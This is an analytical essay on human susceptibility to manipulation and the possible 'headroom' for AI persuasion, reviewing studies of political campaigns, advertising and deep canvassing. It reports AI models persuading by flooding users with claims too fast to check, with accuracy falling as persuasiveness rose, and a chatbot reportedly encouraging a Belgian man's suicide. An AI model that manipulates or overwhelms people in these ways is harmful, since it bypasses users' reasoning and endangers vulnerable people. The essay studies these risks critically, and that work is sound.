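# How far people can be manipulated, and how much further AI could go

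## What manipulation is and what headroom means

Manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. How susceptible people are to it has long been disputed. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review, describes two opposing views. In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. In the 1940s and 1950s, survey researchers followed voters through American presidential campaigns and found that very few changed sides. For decades, most scholars held that mass communication had "minimal effects".

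Conversational AI has reopened the dispute over how far people can be manipulated, and raised the question of whether a machine could do it much better than any human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters did. AI may be able to go much further, or it may already be close to the limit, depending on the headroom, which is the room for improvement above the best human performance. The term means little until we settle what counts as manipulation and how to measure a change of mind.

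### Forms of influence

Influence, the broadest term, covers anything that changes another person's beliefs or behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion changes what a person believes, wants or decides without force, so the person could at least in theory have resisted it.

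Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them, frightening them or exploiting a cognitive bias (a predictable error of judgement). Deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief, but manipulation doesn't require it. Someone can win an argument with their partner by playing on the partner's guilt over an earlier quarrel, without saying anything untrue.

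Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use an example to distinguish rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. The manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late in summer. If she argues that they will earn more commission because shoppers stay out later on long days, she is persuading them rationally. If she puts a gun to their heads, she is coercing them. If she threatens to sack them but has no authority to do it, she is deceiving them, and therefore manipulating them.

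Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for rational influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses the word for both rational and non-rational influence, partly because a person or an AI told to change somebody's opinion will probably mix the two. The broader usage suits the experimental evidence better.

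Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues think it is manipulative when it is hidden. They imagine friends who know that you love martinis but shouldn't drink. If the friends parade fine martinis in front of you, they are only tempting you, because you can see what they are doing and weigh it like anything else. If they quietly fill your social media feed with articles on alcohol and weight gain, they are manipulating you, even though you make the better choice as a result.

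An obvious objection to the hidden-influence account is that much manipulation happens in plain view. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts them as clear cases that the account struggles to cover. Susser and colleagues accept that a guilt trip you know about is not manipulation. They hold that if you gave in to it, either you could not resist and it was coercion, or you could have resisted and were moved by a bad reason.

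In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. This explains gaslighting and misplaced guilt well but nagging badly, since a nagged parent may believe nothing false. Noggle's 2025 version therefore adds a second kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement, as the parent does by finally buying the child a phone. Others have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that a case may have more or less of, with no sharp boundary.

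It would be odd to define manipulation as necessarily hidden when the question is how far people can be moved. A victim who sees through a guilt trip and gives in anyway has been moved just as far as one who never noticed it. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning covers both cases, though it leaves some vagueness about what counts as weakening.

Only some nudges are manipulative. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined "nudge" for a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably shifts their choices without removing any options or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate but not the 10% who die. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness. By that test, nutrition labels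 are not manipulative, but the surgeon's wording may be.

### Two hard cases

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. It differs from lying and from merely omitting something relevant. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. But all advocacy involves selecting facts, as do a barrister's argument and a nutrition label. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line between the rational and the manipulative.

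Much influence falls into this grey area. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes a study in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how more than 13,000 Facebook posts affected people's willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged each viewer more, but few people saw them. A true newspaper story about a doctor who died shortly after vaccination drew tens of millions of views. Unflagged content that encouraged doubt had 46 times the total impact of the flagged falsehoods. The difference came from reach, meaning how many people receive a message and pay attention to it, so the study gives no reason to think selected truths persuade better than lies.

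The doctor's story may not have been manipulation, because Susser and colleagues require intent and the newspaper may not have wanted to discourage anyone. But somebody who sent the same article to a frightened relative to keep her from the clinic would be manipulating her. A reasonable test is whether the listener would change her mind back on learning what the speaker left out, and whether the speaker was counting on her not to learn it. Allen's other example fits this test. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump, and its headline omitted that there were only nine.

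The second case is a flood of claims too fast to check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to persuade by giving information made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so participants saw roughly one claim every 20 seconds, including the time spent reading and typing. Nobody could check every claim at that pace, though each was open to inspection. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate, so the quantity of evidence was a poor guide to its quality.

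El-Sayed and colleagues consider it manipulation masked as rational persuasion to argue with someone in a language or jargon they cannot follow. A flood of claims comes close to this, since the reader understands every sentence but still cannot judge the whole. Yet any textbook also contains more than its reader can verify, and nobody calls textbooks manipulative. The distinction depends on whether people are persuaded because the claims come too fast to check. If the same claims changed as many minds when people had an evening to look them up, then the facts persuaded them, but if most of the effect vanished, the overload did. The 2026 contest with debaters included a slowed-down AI, but the researchers also shortened its messages, so we cannot separate the effect of fewer facts from that of more time to think.

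Most persuasion experiments do not try to separate manipulation from honest argument. They measure how far people moved overall, so a large effect may include a lot of manipulation or very little. Whether manipulative tactics work better than honest argument is a separate empirical question.

### Measuring susceptibility

Susceptibility is how much a person's beliefs or behaviour change in response to a given attempt at influence. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasion attempt or a comparison group and ask for the rating again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, in percentage points.

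The measured effect of persuasion depends on the comparison group. In the debaters' contest, Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control, meaning that the comparison group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This separates the effect of the persuasion from any change caused by chatting for a quarter of an hour or answering the same question twice.

Percentage points are easy to confuse with per cent. In the 2025 experiments, telling the AI to use information raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points on a hundred-point scale. The instruction made the AI 27% more persuasive, which sounds dramatic, but this is the same change as moving the average person about two points further.

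When studies use different scales, researchers often report a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). In an invented example, a 5-point shift among people whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 gives an effect of 0.2. The same shift in a group whose members mostly agreed with each other to begin with, with a standard deviation of 10, gives 0.5. A larger standardised effect therefore does not always mean a larger change of mind.

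All of these can rely on what people say they think, which is easy to change. A participant may shift a slider out of politeness, or because an argument is fresh in mind. So some researchers give more weight to actions that take time or money, such as voting, buying or giving. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude from their review research that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes, and the last of the 2026 experiments measured real-money donations to Save the Children. Another check is durability, the share of an effect that remains after weeks or months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained a month later.

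For actions that people either take or don't take, the usual measure is the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message who change because of it, among those who would not have acted anyway. The formula is

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) × 1 ÷ (1 − share who would act anyway)

The first part corrects for people in the treated group who never received the message. The second excludes people who didn't need persuading. Suppose 30% of a town would give blood without an appeal, and 33% give after everyone reads a letter. The share who give rose by 3 points, but only the other 70% could have been persuaded, so the rate is 3/70, or about 4.3%.

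| Case | Outcome difference | Exposure difference | Would act anyway | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood appeal, everyone reads it (invented) | 3 points | 100% | 30% | 4.3% |
| Blood appeal, half read it (invented) | 3 points | 50% | 30% | 8.6% |
| Voting reminder (hypothetical, from DellaVigna and Gentzkow) | 1 point | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Voter registration card, 1920s experiment (same review) | 9 points | 100% (assumed) | 33% | 13.4% |

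The average effect and the persuasion rate differ widely in the voting reminder example. Turnout rose by only one point, but the letter persuaded half of the recipients who could have been persuaded. The gap is smaller in real data. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) puts the average effect of televised debates on the consistency of people's vote choice at no more than 0.7%, and the persuasion rate from the same data at no more than about 3%.

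The persuasion rate measures only the net change, so if a letter wins over five people and annoys two others into staying at home, it counts three. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) properly defines the rate as the probability that a person acts with the message, given that the same person would not have acted without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The paper's published version concludes that the commonly used measure often overstates the true causal rate. Persuasion rates from different studies are best read as rough magnitudes.

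### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the most that any influencer could achieve and what the best human influencers do achieve, under the same conditions:

headroom = maximum achievable effect − best human effect

Headroom has to be measured with the channel, the length of contact, the target and the outcome all held fixed. If the best human can move a group of voters by 10 points in a ten-minute text chat, and the best possible sequence of messages would move them by 14, the headroom is 4 points. If an AI moved them by 20 points over six months of daily conversation, that result would not be evidence about the 4-point gap, because the human had only ten minutes.

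Some conditions are hard to define. In the 2026 contest, the AI led coached debaters by about 4 points, but the lead fell to zero when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. If speed counts as part of the channel, the experiment found no advantage. It seems more natural to treat text as the channel and fast writing as an ability of the influencer. On that reading, headroom over those debaters was at least about 4 points for that task and audience.

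Experiments can only establish a lower bound on how far people can be manipulated. The maximum depends on every message anyone could send, including those nobody has thought of, and researchers can only try some of them. If they fail to find a more effective message, the limit might be near, or their search might have been poor.

Extreme human cases have the same defect. People have handed their savings to swindlers and their lives to cult leaders, so the maximum effect on some targets, given enough time, is at least that large. But humans achieved these effects, so the cases raise the best human effect along with the lower bound on the maximum. They don't show how much headroom lies between the best human effect and the maximum.

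A questionnaire can't show the limit either. A person who marks 100 can go no higher on the scale, but may still become much more confident or more willing to act. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable. They suggest that this may be partly because the second group had less room left to move. A scale that runs to 100 is also no evidence that anyone could be pushed that far. Yes-or-no actions do have a hard ceiling, because a persuasion rate cannot exceed 100%, but that ceiling is arithmetic and would be the same however easy or hard people were to persuade.

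Games show how much headroom can vary. Noughts and crosses has none, because a child can learn to play it perfectly and even a machine can only draw against a careful opponent. Go had a lot of headroom, but nothing in the record of human play had shown how much. After many centuries of study, human experts seemed close to mastering the game. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, then beat that version by a hundred games to none.

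Jones and Bergen suggest that, just as researchers can train a program to play Go better than they can, they might train one to persuade in ways they could not understand, by finding gaps in people's epistemic vigilance (the mental checks people use to judge whether to believe a source and a claim). The parallel is imperfect because a Go program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time, whereas a persuasive program has to learn what works from people or a good stand-in for them. People can also refuse to listen, a defence that a Go player doesn't have. Persuasion might resemble either game, and it may resemble one in a ten-minute chat about tax policy and the other in a long friendship.

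Expert-surpassing persuasion means doing better than skilled humans at a defined persuasion task, by any margin, so it requires only a little headroom. Superhuman manipulation means manipulation that gets results no human could get under the same conditions, which requires much more headroom. Evidence for the first is often cited as if it established the second.

### Averages, susceptible people and long contact

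"How easily can people be manipulated?" combines three questions: how much manipulation affects a population on average, how much it affects the most susceptible members, and what happens over months or years of contact.

An average effect can hide large differences between individuals. A message that moves everybody by one point has the same average effect as one that moves one person in a hundred by a hundred points and leaves the rest untouched. The difference may not matter much in an election, but it matters a great deal in fraud, because a swindler needs to persuade only a few people and can ignore the rest.

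The political scientist Coppock (2019) claims in *Persuasion in Parallel* that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. If so, the average response is a good guide to nearly everyone's, at least for messages of that sort. But the claim is about information, so it is little help in understanding how a lonely person responds to being courted for money. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the things that affect how susceptible people are.

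The experiments with AI described so far lasted about nine minutes in one case and fourteen in the other, too short to settle how prolonged contact affects people. If one chat shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, ten chats won't necessarily shift it by 100. Part of each effect fades, and later chats may have to change the part of the opinion that is most resistant. Ten chats could also have more than ten times the effect of one, because trust grows and the influencer learns what works on that person. El-Sayed and colleagues add that prolonged interaction lets persuasion proceed in steps too small to notice.

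Single cases often mix these questions. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. The case bears on both vulnerable people and long contact, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much either of these, or the chatbot itself, contributed. It is not evidence of how much a chatbot influences the average user in ten minutes.

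The human benchmark also depends on the question. For average effects on strangers, it is a good canvasser or debater, whom researchers can hire and test. For effects on the most susceptible people, it is a practised con artist, and for the effects of long contact, it is a cult leader or a controlling spouse. Nobody has tested these last three in a randomised trial.

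## How much political campaigns and advertising change people

Political campaigns and advertisers are the best-funded human persuaders, and researchers can measure their effects unusually well. A campaign can randomly choose which voters get a leaflet or a knock on the door, so researchers can compare those voters with the rest. In most such experiments, the average effect is small, and it is close to zero in the last weeks before an American general election. The effect is larger in primaries, votes on ballot measures and one unusual kind of doorstep conversation.

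### Campaign contact before elections

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on real American campaigns' mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts. Based on the 40 experiments that came from earlier work, their best guess was that a contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

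Earlier studies of face-to-face and telephone contact were few and imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a group that runs a large door-to-door operation. The group first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions, so that they would not connect it with a later visit. In the main experiments, canvassers then visited these voters and either asked which issue mattered most to them and made the case for a candidate on that issue, or held a placebo conversation about something else. Both groups included only people who came to the door, so voters the canvassers didn't reach could not dilute the result.

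These conversations made almost no difference to how people voted. Kalla and Broockman combined the results with those of the earlier studies and estimated that personal contact within two months of a general election moved support by 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

The canvassers were competent. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week after the visits, nearly three times the average effect in other primaries. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly 2 points, more than most canvassing achieves.

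The effect of contact depended a great deal on timing. Four studies measured the effect of early contact immediately and again closer to election day. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 points | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television adverts, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
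| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Early persuasion worked, but its effect faded, within a week in the case of television. The same methods had stopped working by the time people were about to vote.

Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels. Near a general election, voters know which candidate belongs to their party, and news coverage has already given them most of the facts they care to remember, so a leaflet can add little that would make them vote for the other party. In a primary, every candidate belongs to the same party, so voters can't use the label to choose and a good argument is more likely to persuade them.

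Some campaigns persuaded people late in the race, usually after spending heavily to find the right audience. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group supporting abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who shared its view. Many did not know that the sitting senator often voted the other way. The group wrote only to these voters, and support shifted by about 4 points. In North Carolina, a canvassing group left flyers attacking the governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers seemed to make black voters more likely to support his Democratic opponent and white voters less likely to, so the canvassing group took many white voters off its list.

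In a shorter summary of the work, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that such targeting in one state gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. That would be a large gain, but the late successes depend partly on comparisons without random assignment, and in the full paper they warn that these successes could be statistical flukes. The experiments also tested one contact at a time and don't measure the effect of a whole campaign or of a candidate changing position.

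### Political adverts

Adverts reach far more people than canvassers can. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned people to watch recent campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, then asked them about the candidates. On average, an advert moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

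Small average effects could hide large effects on some people or in some circumstances, so Coppock and his colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, attack adverts with positive ones, and the primaries with the general election. The differences were mostly small. The researchers estimated that the true effects on voting intention varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which allows for a few useful adverts but not transformative ones.

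Their results also show how a few striking findings can mislead. A later *Errata* note gives the largest positive effect on favourability in any week as 0.43 points. If journals had published only the results from the few statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen big effects in opposite directions and might have invented theories to explain them.

Campaigns now run such tests themselves. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every relevant experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. There were 146 experiments, with 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. Because they include adverts that failed to persuade, publication bias cannot inflate the average effect.

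| Election | Average effect of one advert on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These numbers are probably higher than anything a real campaign achieves, because respondents watched the advert in a survey and answered straight afterwards. The adverts still differed enough to make testing worthwhile. A good but unexceptional advert was about 50% more effective than the average one, and simulations suggested that campaigns should spend over a tenth of their media budget on testing to find such adverts.

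Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the adverts for tone, emotion, new facts, testimonials and other features that academics or consultants believe make adverts persuasive. None of these features reliably predicted success, and those that went with stronger effects in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. Academic theory and professional experience are evidently poor guides to which adverts will persuade people.

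### Removing the adverts altogether

Showing people one extra advert is a weak test when they already see dozens. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the effect of removing political adverts. For the six weeks before the 2020 American election, Meta replaced all the political adverts in the feeds of randomly chosen users with non-political ones. The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 132 political adverts in that time, counting repeats.

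Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, trust in the election or opinion of Donald Trump. The confidence interval for Trump's favourability ruled out changes larger than a tiny 0.024 standard deviations. However, only about a quarter of the presidential adverts were meant to persuade, while nearly half were meant to raise money. Each party also showed its adverts mainly to people who already supported it.

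The experiment could not rule out an effect on votes large enough to decide many elections. Supporters of each party saw mostly their own side's adverts, so Allcott and colleagues could estimate how much a party gained from its adverts. They estimated a gain of 2 net votes per hundred Facebook users, with an interval from slightly below zero to 4.2. A person who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes, so the top of that range would mean about two users in a hundred changing sides.

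Donations show most clearly how an effect can be too small to detect and still be worth paying for. Presidential advertisers spent about $1.39 per Facebook user over the six weeks, net of what the other side spent on the same people, so the adverts had to bring in that much extra per user to break even on donations alone. The estimated increase in donations was 96 cents per user, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of $1.16 to an increase of $3.07. That interval includes zero, so the effect was not statistically significant, but it also includes returns of more than twice what the adverts cost.

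Suppose the adverts brought in $1.74 per user, a profit of 25%. The interval implies a standard error of about $1.08, so an experiment of this size would fail to detect the effect nearly two times out of three. To tell a 25% profit from breaking even, the researchers would have needed roughly 75 times as many people. The adverts could also cover their cost by changing very few people. One user in 250 bringing in an extra $350 would be enough, even if the other 249 ignored every advert.

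### Commercial advertising

Shops and manufacturers face the same statistical problem. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments by American retailers and financial firms. Most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a lot, so spending varies from person to person far more than any plausible advert could change it. An informative experiment can need more than ten million person-weeks of data. Firms may therefore keep buying adverts that don't work, or drop ones that do, without finding out, so the amount they spend is poor evidence that advertising persuades people.

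Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, avoided part of this problem by studying 288 consumer brands at once. They compared sales across places and weeks with more or less television advertising. For the median brand, doubling the advertising went with about 1% more sales, a much smaller effect than earlier research had suggested. More than 80% of the brands would have lost money on a little extra advertising, and only about a third made a profit on their advertising as a whole. The study was not a randomised experiment, but few studies cover as many brands.

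Cruder methods can make advertising look far more powerful. eBay paid search engines to show its adverts, and the people who clicked on them bought a lot. But when eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*). Those people had been on their way to eBay anyway. Adverts on other searches did win over new and occasional customers, but regular customers made most of the clicks, so those adverts lost money on average.

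Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) found the same problem at Facebook in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. They tried to reproduce the results of 15 randomised advertising experiments without the randomisation, using the statistical corrections the industry relies on. The corrected estimates were often badly wrong, even with detailed data on each user. Advertising systems target people who are already likely to buy, so purchases they would have made anyway are attributed to the advert.

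### Psychological targeting

Advertisers might do better by matching messages to personalities than by showing everyone the same one. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), before language models could write the adverts. In three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people, they guessed users' personalities from the pages those users had liked and chose adverts to match. Extraverts and introverts, for example, saw different adverts for beauty products. Adverts that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones.

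The percentages are large because the starting point was so low. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or a little over one per ten thousand people. A 50% increase is less than one extra purchase per ten thousand. That may be useful to an advertiser, but it doesn't show that matching makes a typical person 50% easier to persuade.

Another flaw in the design, which Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity*, is that Matz and colleagues did not randomly assign users to adverts. They chose the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw which advert, and it favours people likely to respond. Those who saw a matched advert may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to personality. Matz and colleagues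 replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but they could not rule it out without random assignment, and the eBay and Facebook studies give good reason to worry about it.

Simpler kinds of matching do little to make conversations more persuasive. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combined eight experiments with 6,139 people and found that canvassers were not meaningfully more persuasive with people of their own age, gender or race. These experiments don't show whether AI can personalise better, since it can adapt what it writes to each individual.

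### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing has clearly been more persuasive than the ordinary campaign visit. The canvasser spends about ten minutes asking a voter about their views and experiences, listens without judging, and exchanges personal stories on the subject.

An early, much-publicised study of canvassing on same-sex marriage reported that the method had a large and lasting effect, and campaigners around the world took it up. Two graduate students, Broockman and Kalla, could not replicate the study, and their concerns led to its exposure as a fraud, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. They then ran a real experiment.

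Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to doors in Miami to talk about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to explain their opinions and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. A comparison group talked about recycling. Of the 501 people who came to the door, those who talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly than those who talked about recycling, on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from cold to warm. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

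The difference was still there three months later. Broockman and Kalla also showed both groups a hostile advert from a real campaign. Support for a law against discrimination fell in both, but it remained higher in the canvassed group. The advert's effect had worn off by three months, while the effect of the conversation remained. The evidence on the law is weaker than that on warmth, because it depends on lenient one-tailed tests and the gap appeared only after the survey explained what "transgender" meant.

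Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) reported three more trials, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The lasting effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, and the closest repeat of the Miami study was about half as effective as the original. In the trial on unauthorised immigrants, the conversations raised the share of sympathetic policies that people strongly supported from 29% to 33%. The change was modest but lasted at least four months, through an election campaign in which the president was attacking immigrants.

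Stories may be part of why the method works. In the same trial, some canvassers made the usual arguments but left out the exchange of stories, and their conversations had no detectable effect. Those conversations were also shorter, averaging 5 minutes instead of 11, which could explain some of the difference. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because in the second trial, canvassers who just showed and discussed a video of a stranger's story did about as well as those who also swapped their own, in less time. Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist an argument partly because giving in would mean admitting they were wrong, and that a story told without judgement spares them this.

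The effects of deep canvassing do not always last. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025) used it to argue for putting fewer people in jail. Support was higher a week later, but the effect did not hold up well after people saw an opposing message or after six months. AI may be able to do some of the canvassing. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues found that prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations right after a chat.

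Deep canvassing differs from an ordinary campaign visit in more than technique. It tries to change how people feel about a group, whereas a campaign asks them to vote against their party. Many of the Miami voters may have had no firm opinion to defend, since Broockman and Kalla suspected that some did not know the word "transgender". The study measured what people said in surveys, not how they voted. The participants were also unusually willing to engage. Of the 68,378 voters Broockman and Kalla invited to the first survey, 1,825 took part and 501 eventually talked to a canvasser.

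### Whether small effects mean that people are hard to persuade

An average effect near zero could mean that people are hard to manipulate, but it could also mean that the contact was too brief, opposing messages cancelled each other out, audiences had already heard the arguments, or the messages were poor.

Brief contact is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Most of the experiments measure the effect of one more visit or advert in a campaign that contains thousands. If each contact won over one voter in 800 and the effects added up, twenty contacts would win over one in forty, which could decide a close race. The Facebook experiment is a better test because it removed six weeks of adverts, and it still found almost no change in attitudes. But people scroll past an advert in seconds, and the same users still saw political adverts on television. Deep canvassing shows that ten minutes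 can be enough to change attitudes lastingly on some subjects. None of these studies tested months of contact with the same persuader.

Cancelling out is easier to deal with. If one party's leaflet gained it 2 points and the other party's reply took them back, the polls would not move. But if the first party sent its leaflet to a random half of voters, its support should still be 2 points higher in that half than in the other, because the other party wouldn't know whom to reply to. Kalla and Broockman looked for such gaps and found almost none near general elections. Effects could also cancel out if people reacted in opposite ways, as they seem to have done to the flyers in North Carolina. Coppock and colleagues looked for that in 2016 and found little of it, at least between the groups they compared.

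Competition can weaken persuasion without cancelling it, though. A voter who hears both sides every day has less use for one more argument from either. This is similar to saturation, for which the evidence is mixed. Most voters in the canvassing experiments were not visited by any other canvasser, so they cannot have been tired of visits. Canvassing and adverts also worked in hard-fought primaries, where voters hear from many campaigns. Coppock and colleagues found that adverts changed favourability as much in battleground states as elsewhere, even though battleground states get far more advertising. However, their estimate of the effect on voting intention was 1.7 points lower in battleground states, with a standard error of 1 point. That difference could easily be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect from saturation and is larger than the average effect of an advert.

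It is more plausible that voters are saturated with information than with adverts. A voter who has received no leaflets may still know everything they contain. In that case, a small effect shows that the persuader had nothing new to offer, but not how the voter would respond to something new.

Poor messages explain part of the pattern. Canvassers who exchanged stories as well as arguing had a lasting effect, while arguments alone had none, so ordinary practice was clearly not the best available. In the Swayable archive, an advert two standard deviations above average, roughly the best of forty, would have moved vote choice by about 5.3 points in 2018 and 1.4 points in the 2020 presidential race. A persuader who could always find such adverts would have roughly double the effect of an average advert, which is a sizeable gain for a campaign but still a small change in the public. However, the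 archive covers only adverts that were made, and consultants who cannot predict which of their own adverts will work have probably not found the best possible ones.

The Ohio canvassing helps separate some of these explanations. The organisation ran much the same programme in late August and again in the weeks before the vote. It gained about 6 points in August and nothing before the vote, a difference too large to put down to chance. The length of the conversations and the quality of the message stayed roughly the same, so they can't explain the drop. But by October voters had heard more from both sides and were settling on a party. How easily people can be persuaded seems to depend heavily on what they already know and how firmly they have decided, so the near-zero effects in general elections are a poor guide to choices where people have no party to follow and have heard only one side.

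## How far cognitive biases can be used to steer choices

A manipulator can steer people's choices without changing their opinions by exploiting cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement that often come from mental shortcuts. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who wrote that hacking someone's mind means identifying their biases and exploiting them.

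A cognitive bias is of much use to a manipulator only if its effect is large enough to be worth the trouble, works again on new people, and occurs in choices that people care about. Psychologists often demonstrate biases by asking volunteers about things they have never considered and will never think about again. That can establish that a bias exists, but it is weak evidence about how people make choices that matter to them, such as choosing a mortgage.

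### Anchoring, framing and defaults

Anchoring shifts people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. People first asked whether Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guess a lower height than people first asked whether it is lower than 45,500 feet. Framing changes people's choices by describing the same options differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 example, a disease threatens 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as one in which 400 would certainly die.

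Both effects replicated in the Many Labs project, in which Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 findings with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Anchoring was at least as strong as in the original research, and framing was about half as strong but clearly present. But the questions, such as the height of Everest or how to respond to an imaginary disease, don't matter much to the people answering them. Anchors should influence people less when they already know roughly what something is worth, and a rival can undo a frame by describing the choice the other way.

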